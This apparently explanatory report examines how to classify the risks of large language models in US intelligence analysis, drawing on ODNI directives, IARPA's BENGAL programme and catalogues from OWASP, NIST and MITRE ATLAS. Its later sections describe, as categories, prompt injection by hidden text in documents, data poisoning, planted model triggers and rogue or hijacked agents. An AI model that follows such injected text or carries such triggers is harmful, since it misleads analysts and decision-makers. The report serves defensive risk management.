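# Classifying the risks of large language models in intelligence analysis

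## What intelligence analysts do with language models

Large language models are programs that generate text from patterns in very large collections of writing. Intelligence agencies use them to search, translate and summarise material, and have begun to use them to draft reports for officials. The models can invent facts, slant an assessment, reveal secrets or repeat a falsehood that an adversary planted. Anyone managing these risks has to classify them first, because a falsehood the model invented and one an adversary planted can look identical but need different remedies. In 2023 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, asked for frameworks for classifying these risks.

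Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, where the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets common rules for the 18 agencies of the intelligence community. Other services use the technology too. Britain's MI6 was already using AI in 2024, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). But the American rules on what counts as sound analysis are public, so they can be used to judge when a model has failed.

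### From collection to the decision-maker's desk

In *AI and expertise*, Martin (the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst) writes that government decision-makers delegate both observing the world and interpreting it to intelligence services, since a policymaker cannot sit in on another country's deliberations. The delegated work has roughly six stages: collection, processing, analysis, drafting, review and dissemination.

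In the collection stage, officers recruit human sources, satellites photograph missile sites, and agencies intercept messages. There is little evidence that language models are used at this stage. ExecutiveGov reported in July 2026 that the intelligence committee of the House of Representatives had approved a bill that would greatly increase funding for access to frontier models, the most capable ones available, for collection and cyber operations. This shows that legislators want to fund such uses, but it is weak evidence of what collectors do today.

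Processing turns collected material into something an analyst can read, and the use of language models at this stage is better documented. The CIA tested 300 AI projects in a year, including some in data processing and translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. The agency also built Osiris, a generative tool that summarizes large volumes of open-source intelligence (material from public sources such as news and social media). All 18 US intelligence agencies use Osiris, according to Collins (2026) in *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC*.

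Analysts then work out what the material means, draft a report and send it through review. The clearest account of models' role at these stages comes from a speech that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, gave on 9 April 2026. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that he described "coworkers" built into the agency's analytic platforms. They would help with triage and flag trends for people to investigate. They would also help draft key judgments, the main conclusions of a report, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards. Ellis added that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That is hard to reconcile with its helping to draft key judgments, which state the results of that thinking. If one model both drafts a judgment and checks it, it may well miss its own errors.

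Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Government Executive reports only that AI generated it, while Semafor says it was written without human involvement and The Decoder, citing Politico, calls it fully autonomous. The risk differs depending on whether an officer checked the model's report or nobody read it before it went out. Government Executive's weaker account is safer to rely on, because the short public descriptions do not make clear which happened.

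Published material on dissemination, the stage when finished intelligence reaches its readers, deals more with labels than with tools. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 505, requires agencies to tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. Agencies are exempt when operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent notification, so a missing label does not prove that no model was involved.

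The agencies are under pressure to adopt AI faster. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) describes a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that ordered them to speed up their purchases of AI. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, planned a new mission centre for AI from October. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency could not "afford to wait for a risk-free approach", as quoted in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Ellis expects all of the CIA's analytic platforms to have AI coworkers within two years, and officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

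### How a model produces text, and what retrieval and agents add

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, usually a likely one, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again. The probability that the model assigns to a whole passage is therefore a product:

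P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Developers first train the model to predict existing text. They then train it to follow instructions, work through problems at length and, with partial success, indicate when it has no answer.

Each factor in that product describes how well a token fits the preceding text, not how likely the resulting statement is to be true. Suppose a model has written "The brigade left its base on" and no source gives a date. "Monday" still fits the sentence well. A well-trained model may change course and write that the date is unknown, but the mechanism does not guarantee this, and a sentence with an invented date reads as smoothly as a correct one.

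Retrieval makes a model's plausible answers more likely to be true by giving it relevant documents to draw on. In a common design, software cuts an archive into short passages and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an analyst asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and adds them to the model's input. The model then answers, citing the passages if instructed to. This lets an agency use a model on last night's reporting, or on secret reporting that was not in its training data. The search can still miss an important passage, the model can blend a passage with something from its training, and the passage itself can be false.

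An agent is a model that takes actions through tools. The model writes a request in a set format, such as a database query, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. This cycle repeats until the task is done. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that the committee reported in May 2026, contains a useful definition. It covers systems that, given an objective, determine the actions to take and can execute them directly on information systems, data or outside services, and it excludes systems that only produce information or advice for a person to act on. The distinction matters because a reader may spot a mistake in a summary before acting on it, whereas an agent may already have altered a file or sent a query before anyone notices the mistake. The bill would have the Director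 of National Intelligence consider a taxonomy of such agents' autonomy and security risks, along with logs of their actions and ways to reverse them.

### The standards that analysis has to meet

An output can be called a failure only against a standard, and for American analysts that standard is Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive grew out of two intelligence disasters, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the false judgements about Iraqi weapons. Commissions investigated both, and Congress drew on their findings when it required ODNI to make someone responsible for the integrity of analysis, which led to the formal standards (Belfer Center, 2024). ODNI issued the first version in 2007 and replaced it in January 2015.

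ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text now in force with later amendments, sets five standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political consideration, timely and based on all available sources, and it must apply nine rules of tradecraft. Five of the nine concern relevance, clear argument, consistency with earlier judgements, accuracy and the use of visuals. The other four bear most directly on language models:

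- Sourcing. Analysts identify the sources behind a judgement and describe their quality and credibility, including their access, their motives, the age of the information and the possibility of deception.
- Uncertainty. Analysts state how likely a development is and how confident they are in the basis for that estimate, and they explain what causes the uncertainty.
- Evidence and judgement. Readers must be able to tell reported information from the analyst's assumptions and conclusions. Where an argument hangs on an assumption, the analyst states it and explains what follows if it is wrong.
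- Alternatives. Analysts assess other plausible explanations, above all when uncertainty is large or when an improbable event would have severe effects.

For likelihood, the directive fixes the vocabulary. An analyst picks terms from one of two parallel sets, each tied to a range of percentages.

| First set of terms | Second set of terms | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
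| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale has no term for 0% or 100%, and neighbouring ranges share an endpoint, so a 20% chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". A product that mixes the two sets of terms must carry a disclaimer. Analysts must also distinguish likelihood, which concerns an event ("The brigade will probably return by spring"), from confidence, which concerns the evidence ("We have low confidence in this judgement, which rests on one source"). The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence because readers confuse them. A model that learned English from general writing, where "likely" has no fixed range,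 may break these rules, and its draft can use every word in the table correctly as English and still misstate the odds.

The directive does not mention AI. Its amendments since 2015 cover annual training for analysts and the office of the ombuds, who hears complaints about slanted analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' list of directives also shows no AI amendment as of July 2026, but this is weak evidence because the list omits the training and ombuds amendments too.

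In Directive 505, ODNI requires agencies, where relevant, to design and deploy AI so that staff can meet the standards in Directive 203 and its companion on sourcing, Directive 206. The same rules therefore apply to a judgement drafted by a model as to any other. Staff remain accountable for any analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to challenge and reject its output. A separate standard, which ODNI signed on 2 December 2024, gives instructions for citing AI-generated reporting and AI services, according to Federal News Network.

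A Senate bill would write Directive 203 into law, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It would also add a requirement that most reports of 300 words or more include a section explaining their sourcing, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives and any change from earlier judgements. The President's Daily Brief would be exempt. Most of the bill's duties apply to the "product", whether a person or a model drafted it, but the duty of objectivity applies to "an analyst", who must be aware of their own assumptions. It is unclear how that duty would work for text from a model.

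### Vulnerability, threat, failure mode and harm

People who write about AI risk often use these four words loosely. An invented example shows how they differ. An analyst asks a retrieval tool to summarise a dozen reports on a missile brigade. Report 4 comes from a human source in the brigade's headquarters who has a long record of accuracy. Report 9 is a local news item that repeats a rumour. The summary states that the brigade has left its base and cites report 4, but only report 9 contains that claim.

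A vulnerability is a property of a model, or of the system around it, that makes it prone to fail under attack, misuse or normal use. Here the vulnerability existed before the analyst typed anything: the model generates citations such as "4" by the same process as every other token, and no part of the system checks that the cited report contains the claim.

A threat is an actor, event or condition that can turn the vulnerability into harm. In the mildest case, the threat is a condition: two reports have similar wording, and a deadline leaves no time to open them. In a worse case, the vulnerability is the same but the threat is an actor, a foreign service that placed the rumour in the newspaper.

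The failure mode is the recognisable way the model goes wrong, in this case by attributing a real claim to the wrong real source. Testers can count these errors across a thousand summaries without knowing what caused any of them.

Harm is the damage that follows when nobody catches the failure. Here, readers trust a rumour as if it came from a proven source, and a commander may move forces because of it. If the analyst opens report 4 and corrects the citation, the failure still happened but caused no harm.

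Vulnerabilities, threats and consequences call for different responses. An engineer can address the vulnerability by adding a check that compares each citation with its document. Counterintelligence officers can look for the foreign service that exploits it. Neither step measures how much harm a wrong citation would do, which depends on the decision based on it. A scheme that lists "wrong citation", "hostile state" and "bad decision" as three separate risks counts one chain of events three times.

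### Why intelligence work needs its own categories

A wrong citation would trouble a law firm or a hospital as well. Several conditions of intelligence work change what it means.

Sources are secret, and exposure can make them useless or get them killed. An accurate summary can therefore do damage if it contains a detail that only one person could have reported. Directive 505 covers a related danger, that an AI system could reveal or recreate classified data to which it has been exposed. Where this is plausible, the system's output by default takes the highest classification of all that data, even if the output looks harmless. A catalogue of errors based on whether output is true or false would miss both dangers.

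Adversaries also hide true information and supply false information. Directive 203 calls this "denial and deception" and lists it among the factors that affect a source's quality. If a model faithfully summarises a planted document, the summary will still be wrong, and a test that only compares summaries with their documents would not detect the error.

The evidence is also often sparse. A judgement about a closed government may rest on two or three reports, so one misplaced citation can change the whole assessment. The same error would barely matter in a summary of five hundred news stories. The truth may emerge years later or never, which makes it hard to measure how often a model errs on important questions. Directive 203 requires analysts to identify the gaps in what they know, but fluent text tends to hide them.

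Each of these conditions also occurs in other fields. Fraud investigators face people who plant false records, and doctors often decide on little evidence. Intelligence analysis is unusual because the conditions occur together and the reader can do so little about them. ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, has analysts cite their sources in numbered endnotes, and in the brigade example the endnote would cite report 4. A policymaker who cannot open report 4 or question the person behind it would see a genuine report number and a genuine description of a reliable source, attached to a claim that came from a newspaper.

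## Choosing a framework written for intelligence work

On 31 July 2023 IARPA asked outside organisations how to classify the ways language models can fail an intelligence analyst. The notice, IARPA's *Characterizing Large Language Model Biases, Threats and Vulnerabilities RFI* (2023), gave them three weeks to answer and offered no contract. HSToday (2023) printed more of the notice, in which IARPA said it wanted frameworks to "categorize and characterize vulnerabilities and threats" specifically in intelligence analysis.

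According to Burgan, who covered the request for the trade publication MeriTalk, IARPA wanted frameworks for classifying the whole range of problems, descriptions of particular problems and their impacts, new methods to detect problems or protect users from them, and new methods to quantify confidence in a model's output. Measuring confidence goes beyond classification, but it is relevant to intelligence work because an analyst who must state a confidence level under Directive 203 needs some way to tell a model's well-supported sentences from its poorly supported ones.

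The request also distinguished "white box" models, where the user has some privileged access to the code or parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), from "black box" models, where the user has none. An agency that rents a commercial model may see only its text output. It can ask the same question twenty times and measure how much the answers vary, but it cannot examine the parameters for signs of tampering. An agency that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can do both. A framework that pairs each vulnerability with a test should therefore specify the access each test requires, or some users will plan checks they cannot run.

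### BENGAL's four topics

Within three months IARPA had drafted a research programme on the same subject, called BENGAL. The draft, *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) Targeted Super Seedling* (2023), has four topics. IARPA suggested 15 subtopics and let teams propose others.

| Topic | Suggested research |
|---|---|
| Biases and diverse analytical perspectives | Measure bias, for example against a chosen collection of texts; map perspectives and the differences between them; find analysts' blind spots; generate the view a particular group would take; learn from simulated dialogue between models with different biases |
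| Hallucinations and inferences | Obtain valuable inferences where there is no ground-truth evidence; quantify confidence in an output and explain it; investigate whether hallucinations are inevitable |
| Safe information flow in sensitive environments | Make a model "unlearn" a person or document; remove sensitive details from a text while keeping its meaning; detect attempts, by a user or a model, to piece together a secret from harmless facts |
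| Imperfect or poisoned sources | Evaluate a source's reliability; infer its intentions; quantify how far sources corroborate one another; extract reliable information from incomplete or biased content |

IARPA framed two of the topics as trade-offs. An agency could reduce hallucinations by letting a model state only what a trusted document supports, but IARPA considers that too restrictive because good inferences often go beyond the documents. Suppose one report describes fuel trucks arriving at the missile brigade's base and another mentions that all leave has been cancelled. No report states that the brigade is about to move, but an analyst would want the model to raise the possibility. Secrecy involves a similar trade-off, because restricting information too tightly can stop agencies from sharing a warning in time.

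The topics work less well as categories for sorting errors, because they overlap. In the earlier example, a summary credited a newspaper rumour about the brigade to a trusted human source. That error belongs under hallucinations, because the cited report does not contain the claim. If a foreign service planted the rumour, the error also belongs under poisoned sources. IARPA's term "threat mode" covers both accidental by-products of training and flaws that a designer put into a model on purpose, so anyone who borrows a BENGAL team's list will have to separate threats from failure modes again. None of the 15 subtopics directly addresses automation bias, a person's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

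### How BENGAL teams work and who tests them

Each team has to set out its own taxonomy of threat modes within its topic, then build software to find them. IARPA compares the software to a virus scanner. According to *BENGAL Program Overview* (McKinnon, 2023), a presentation by the programme's first manager, the teams share no tasks, and each proposes its own project, metrics and targets. A team's categories stay concrete because its software has to detect them. However, five teams could produce five taxonomies that do not fit together, and the draft does not ask anyone to merge them. IARPA's 2023 request for frameworks has therefore led to several partial ones.

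BENGAL is what IARPA calls a "super seedling", a short programme that McKinnon says is meant to take an idea "from disbelief to doubt". Each team can receive up to $4 million over two 12-month phases. In the first phase, the team builds a prototype and delivers preliminary software and performance reports in months 4, 7 and 10. The second phase is optional and ends in a demonstration. Three times per phase, an independent group checks each team's results, either by validating tests at the team's site or by rerunning them on its own equipment. IARPA uses the results to decide which teams continue, and it rejects proposals whose tests outsiders could not replicate.

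The independent checks are a strength, but a limited one. Teams supply both the metrics and the data, including any data the testers use, so a successful test shows that a tool does what its makers promised on material they chose, not that the taxonomy covers the errors analysts meet. IARPA also excluded work that needs classified data, so a team studying leaks must simulate a secure environment with unclassified material. Each tool must work across different models and versions, which makes the results easier to reuse because it discourages categories based on the quirks of a single model. Agencies will decide how to use the finished tools, according to IARPA's *Using BENGAL to Reveal Large Language Models’ Stripes* (2023).

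### Who was selected, and what they have published

IARPA's current page for the programme, *BENGAL*, lists Carnegie Mellon University, Columbia University, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California as lead organisations. Los Alamos National Laboratory does the independent testing.

The sources give different start dates for the work. McKinnon planned a start in summer 2024, and Hansen (2024) reported that IARPA had chosen its teams and that the programme had begun that year. IARPA's current page describes "a two-year effort beginning in 2026", so it would end in about 2028. A delay would explain the difference, but IARPA does not mention one.

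The page also lists only three topics and no longer includes bias, although the programme's name still begins with "Bias Effects". IARPA's December 2023 fact sheet, *BENGAL* (2023), gave the aim as understanding "LLM biases, threats and vulnerabilities", but the same sentence on the current page omits "biases". IARPA gives no reason for the change. A slanted assessment still breaks Directive 203, so anyone who builds a classification on the three current topics should add bias back.

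Few results are public so far. One project, CEDAR, aims to reduce hallucinations while preserving a model's implicit inferences, according to the Siebel School's *CEDAR project aims to reduce LLM hallucinations*. Kathleen McKeown of Columbia leads the project, which includes researchers at the University of Illinois.

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), who acknowledge BENGAL funding, report a more detailed result in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. They wanted a detector of machine-written text whose verdicts a person could inspect. They began with a small open model and used sparse autoencoders to break its internal activity into separate features. Another model wrote a short description of each feature, then used the description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to other texts. The researchers kept the features whose descriptions led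 to accurate predictions and trained a simple classifier on them. An auditor can see which features led to a verdict and read their descriptions.

On one set of texts unlike the training data, their best version caught 89.2% of the machine-written texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the human-written ones. A conventional detector built from the same model caught 53.2% at the same false-alarm rate. On texts similar to the training data, the conventional detector did better, catching 98.9% against 81.4%.

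Detecting machine-written text could help an analyst judge sources, because a sudden run of machine-written articles may be a sign of a planted story. But machine-written text is not necessarily false, and an honest reporter may use a model to translate. A 5% error rate would also wrongly flag 500 of every 10,000 articles written by people. Dugan and colleagues have in mind settings such as education and peer review, so the method would still need testing on the foreign-language and deliberately deceptive material that intelligence analysts read.

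### A 2023 scheme with ten categories

In September 2023, a month after IARPA's deadline, two researchers at the defence company RTX published a complete scheme in *LLMs for Multi-Modal Knowledge Extraction and Analysis in Intelligence/Safety-Critical Applications* (Israelsen and Sarkar, 2023). They reviewed about 20 papers on the weaknesses of language models. They use "vulnerability" in the same broad sense as the brigade example, covering failures in normal use as well as attacks. They sort vulnerabilities into ten categories: alignment, reliability, safety and privacy, fairness, social norms, cyber-related problems, misuse, robustness, explainability and supply chain.

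They then assign the categories to three stages of a model's life: data preparation, training and deployment. Robustness applies to all three stages, but misuse applies only to deployment, because nobody can misuse a model before it answers prompts.

The scheme is now mainly of historical interest. The newest models it covers date from 2023, and its evidence is narrower than a review of 20 papers suggests. The main table divides the ten categories into 57 sub-categories and cites sources for each, but it is largely a merger of two existing lists. It cites a survey of trustworthy language models by Liu and colleagues for 30 sub-categories, and a list of security risks from the OWASP Foundation, which publishes guidance on software security, for another 10. These 40 sub-categories make up 70% of the table, and 34 of them have no other source.

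The merger also left duplicates:

- "Poisoning attacks", from the survey, and "training data poisoning", from OWASP, are both under robustness.
- "Information leaking" and "sensitive information disclosure" are both under safety and privacy.
- "Prompt attacks" are under robustness, while "prompt injection" is under cyber-related problems.

Suppose an agency used this table to record 20 incidents in which hidden text in a document took control of a model. If staff split them evenly between the two prompt labels, each label would show only 10 incidents of the same problem, and a different team might end up responsible for each half.

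Israelsen and Sarkar set out to survey a fast-growing literature, not to build a system for recording incidents, and they warn that their assignment of categories to stages is inexact. Their table would be hard to turn into such a system. The brigade error could count as "hallucination" or as "misinformation", which they define as incorrect output. A planted news story fits the stages poorly because Israelsen and Sarkar place poisoning in data preparation, while a retrieval tool may fetch a false story long after the model has gone into service. Two of their seven examples of safety-critical uses involve intelligence analysis, but the categories are the same for all seven.

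### Separating malice from accident

*The Rapid Rise of Generative AI* (Janjeva, Harris and colleagues, 2023) mainly distinguishes malicious uses of AI from "improper AI adoption", which means acquiring or deploying AI systems in inappropriate and misguided ways. It divides malicious uses into digital, physical and political threats, such as fraud, instructions for making weapons, and disinformation. It draws on interviews with more than 50 experts, conducted for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

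Many of the interviewees considered these unintended risks a greater threat than hostile states or lone attackers. This was expert opinion in 2023, not based on a count of incidents, but it is a useful corrective for agencies that train their staff to look for an enemy. The researchers' most sobering example is the British Post Office's faulty Horizon computer system, which involved no attacker and no language model. Over 14 years, more than 700 postmasters were prosecuted for theft and false accounting, mainly on evidence from Horizon.

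The distinction helps an agency decide whom to call, since counterintelligence officers investigate enemies and managers correct bad purchases. It has two weaknesses as a way to sort an analyst's errors. First, most of the malicious uses in the report are things that criminals and foreign states do to the public, which an analyst might write about. Only a small part of the report concerns attacks on an agency's own models. Second, the categories overlap. The report covers cybersecurity under malicious threats and includes employees who paste company secrets into chatbots, although those employees are usually careless.

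The more serious difficulty is that an analyst has to record an error the day they find it, but learning its cause could take months. When a summary repeats a false rumour, for example, nobody may know yet whether a foreign service planted it or a local reporter made a mistake.

### What policing adds

A more recent catalogue from British policing, *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026), starts from the tasks a model performs. It divides the criminal justice system of England and Wales into eight stages and lists 15 tasks that a language model could take on in the first four. Five belong to police intelligence: summarising documents, summarising graphics, summarising video, searching video and redacting sensitive material. Another eight, including translating interviews and drafting witness statements, belong to investigations.

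Calder and colleagues instead identify 17 risks and group them by what people can observe about a tool. Seven concern its outputs, three its inputs, two its evaluation and five its engineering. The researchers cover the tasks through 42 examples of how a risk could affect a case. They are interested in two kinds of damage: a case wrongly going ahead and a case wrongly stopping.

Hertfordshire police, for example, trialled a tool called ADA, which drafts witness statements from interviews. In one statement, the tool added that a woman was of average height with brown hair, although nobody had described her in the interview. An invented detail like this could make a weak case look stronger. Even if an officer removes the detail, the police should disclose the faulty draft, and defence lawyers could use it to suggest that the witness had changed their story.

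How much an omission matters depends on the task and on what would have happened without the tool. If a model omits part of a witness's account, the outcome of a trial may change. But a model that misses some frames when searching video for a cyclist may still be useful if there was too much footage for people to search in time.

If a model rewrites two officers' statements about one incident, the statements may come out nearly identical, and the defence can suggest collusion. In an intelligence agency, the likely mistake is that a reader takes similar conclusions for independent agreement. Two analysts who draft with the same model may agree only because both drafts contain the same assumption from the model.

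This catalogue also has overlaps. In different places, Calder and colleagues treat a safety filter's removal of a witness's swearing as a problem of completeness, accuracy and linguistic style. Such overlap does little harm in a list meant to alert police and lawyers to risks, but it would distort a count of incidents. Like BENGAL's subtopics, the 17 risks lack a separate entry for people who trust a tool too much, though the researchers stress the importance of human review.

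An intelligence agency could keep most of these groups but would need its own measure of damage. It could ask whether an unsound judgement reached a decision-maker, or a sound warning did not, instead of following a case through the courts. It would also have to do more of its own checking, because the reader of an intelligence report usually cannot question the source, whereas defence lawyers in court have a reason and a chance to find errors in a statement.

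### Which axis to sort by

These schemes sort risks along different axes, and most mix several. Four are common, and the brigade error has a place on each.

| Axis | Where the brigade error goes | Who would use it most |
|---|---|---|
| Life-cycle stage | Deployment, when the tool retrieves reports and drafts the summary | Engineers and purchasing staff |
| Cause | No check that the cited report contains the claim, and possibly a planted story | Security and counterintelligence officers |
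| Analytic task | Summarising several reports | Analysts and their managers |
| Consequence | A commander moves forces because of a rumour, or nothing happens because an analyst corrects the citation | Officials who decide which uses to allow |

Classifying risks by life-cycle stage shows who can fix a problem and when. An agency buying a commercial model cannot change how the developer trained it, but it can ask for test results before signing, and it controls the retrieval system it builds around the model. Classifying by stage is less useful for problems that arise at several stages. Israelsen and Sarkar's robustness category covers all three stages, so an engineer cannot tell from the label alone where to start.

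The argument for sorting by cause is the strongest, because the remedy depends on the cause. But investigators often learn the cause late or never. An agency that sorts this way needs a category for unknown causes and a routine for updating old records. Otherwise staff will guess the cause, and the statistics will reflect their guesses.

Classifying risks by task lets managers write rules in advance, because analysts know what task they are doing before anything goes wrong. A manager might allow a model to translate newspapers but not to draft key judgements. This approach leads to repetition, since most failures can occur in most tasks. Combining the policing catalogue's 15 tasks with its 17 risks would produce 255 entries, many of them nearly the same. Agents make tasks harder to separate, because a single request may lead a model to search, translate, summarise and draft before a person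 sees anything.

Consequences matter most to the people who answer for a decision, and classifying risks by consequence helps an agency focus on preventing the worst mistakes. But it is a poor way to record errors, because an agency that recorded only harmful cases would have no record of near misses, which are probably more numerous and easier to learn from.

For a working system, the best starting point is the failure that a checker can see by comparing an output with its sources, such as a claim missing from the cited report or a relevant report left out. Calder and colleagues chose their groups for a similar reason. The checker can record the failure and the task immediately, and that record stays correct even if investigators later change their minds about the cause. Investigators can add the cause and life-cycle stage as they learn more, and rate the consequence separately.

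An agency can test any such scheme with little effort before adopting it by having two people independently sort the same 50 past errors. If they often choose different categories, the definitions overlap or are too vague. If many errors end up under "other", the scheme is missing a category.

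## Using general catalogues of AI risk

An agency can borrow part of its classification from catalogues that other organisations publish and update. Four are especially useful: OWASP's ranked lists of software risks, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, MITRE's ATLAS knowledge base, and the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Security specialists wrote the first three with attackers in mind, so they fit deliberate attacks much better than the many analysts' errors that involve no attacker.

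### OWASP's ranked lists

OWASP's Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications is for people who build language models into software. Hundreds of AI security experts contributed to the 2026 edition, according to OWASP (2026). The fullest public summary of the ranking is *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security company Invicti.

| 2026 rank | Entry | 2025 rank | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
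| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | Input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | Confidential data that gets out through an unauthorised channel |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 | Damaging actions by a model with too many tools, permissions or freedoms |
| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 | Weaknesses in data, models and components that come from outside |
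| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Tampering with the data that shapes a model or that it searches |
| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | Requests that run up huge computing costs or disrupt the service |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Wrong, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that looks credible |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7, as System Prompt Leakage | Disclosure of instructions and other text meant to stay hidden from the user |
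| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the numerical search that many retrieval systems use |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | Software that passes on a model's output without enough checking |

OWASP's ranking gives three-quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one-quarter to a record of incidents. OWASP's team took 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and found enough detail to classify 6,639 of them. On the incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, in Infosecurity Magazine, quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if successful attacks were rare for some other reason.

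Misinformation shows the opposite pattern, with voters ranking it near the bottom and the incident record placing it near the top. Invicti describes this as the widest gap on the list. The gap matters to intelligence agencies because most of an analyst's errors with a language model would fall under this entry. The ranks themselves transfer poorly to intelligence work, because agencies are unlikely to report classified failures to public databases and the voters attack and defend software rather than write assessments.

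OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, from the previous edition, shows how an entry is written. It gives a definition and the main causes, followed by common examples, ways to prevent the problem, sample scenarios and references. In one example, an airline's chatbot misinformed travellers and the airline then lost a court case. The scenarios are headed "Example Attack Scenarios", but one has no attacker and describes a company that releases an inaccurate medical chatbot.

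The entry also includes "overreliance", or users trusting a model's output without verifying it. This puts a model's failure and a person's failure under one label. An agency that used the label in its records could not tell whether it needed a better model or better staff training.

In *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, Li and Fung criticise earlier surveys of model security for a related confusion. Those surveys list prompt injection and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) as two kinds of attack, although the first is a technique and the second is an objective. OWASP's list has the same weakness, because prompt injection is a technique and the disclosure of sensitive information is one of its possible results. If hidden text on a web page makes a model reveal a secret report, the incident belongs under both entries. An agency can avoid arguments about which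 entry is correct by recording the technique and the result in separate fields.

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for agents on 9 December 2025. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* names goal hijacking, tool misuse, privilege abuse, memory poisoning and rogue agents among the risks on it. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers a model used as a component of an application, while the agent list covers a model that can use tools, carry memory between sessions and cause effects elsewhere. The owner of a tool that only summarises reports needs the LLM list, but needs both lists if the tool can also query databases and send requests to other offices.

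### Catalogues of attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The team included researchers from a university, Cisco and the American and British governments' AI institutes. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, knowledge, capabilities and access. It treats generative systems, such as language models, separately from predictive ones, such as software that recognises objects in images.

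The index for generative AI has five headings: availability violations, integrity violations, privacy compromises, misuse violations and supply chain attacks. Integrity violations make the system's output wrong, while availability violations stop people from using the system. The index lists 13 distinct types of attack in 20 places, because some serve several goals. Ordinary prompt injection appears under four headings, and indirect prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, appears under three.

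NIST gives each type of attack one identifier, which stays the same wherever the type appears. Indirect prompt injection is always NISTAML.015, so an agency that logs the identifier can count all such attacks together, whatever the attacker's goal. Israelsen and Sarkar's 2023 table has no such safeguard against duplicates. The identifiers still need a date beside them because NIST has acknowledged an error on the page where the index begins and intends to correct it in a later version. For each group of attacks, NIST describes the techniques, then the defences and their limits.

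Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that occur without an attacker, such as inaccuracy. They would exclude the brigade error, a rumour credited to the wrong report, if the model had just confused two similar reports. They also decline to recommend how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on the use. NIST has a separate profile for generative AI, AI 600-1, and OWASP's 2026 list includes a mapping to it.

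ATLAS is a knowledge base of the ways adversaries attack AI systems, with defences and case studies. It is published by MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. It sorts attacks first by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given step) and then by technique (how the attacker tries to achieve it). The May 2026 release had 16 tactics and about 101 techniques, or about 170 with sub-techniques, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. EC-Council, which trains security staff, counts 57 case studies and 35 defensive measures.

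Two of the tactics are specific to AI. "AI Model Access" covers how much access an attacker has, from querying a public service to holding the model's parameters. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation, such as building a hidden trigger to plant in a model. The levels of access resemble the distinction between black-box and white-box models in IARPA's request, but they describe what an attacker can do to a model rather than how its owner can test it.

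Each technique also has a maturity level that reflects the evidence for its use. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines "feasible", for instance, as shown to work in a research or academic setting. The levels help a security team deal with proven attacks first. They are less reassuring for an intelligence agency. Its likely attackers include foreign services that try to keep their methods out of public case studies, so a technique that is only "feasible" in ATLAS may already be in secret use.

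ATLAS changes quickly. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, and by the following May the total had grown by about half. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that ATLAS now has monthly releases. They credit 16 outside organisations with helping expand it, including Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike and several banks. The project has also begun to write scripts that imitate attacks, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and plans to release the code. An agency could use such scripts to check whether a category in its records matches a weakness in its own system.

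### A catalogue of other catalogues

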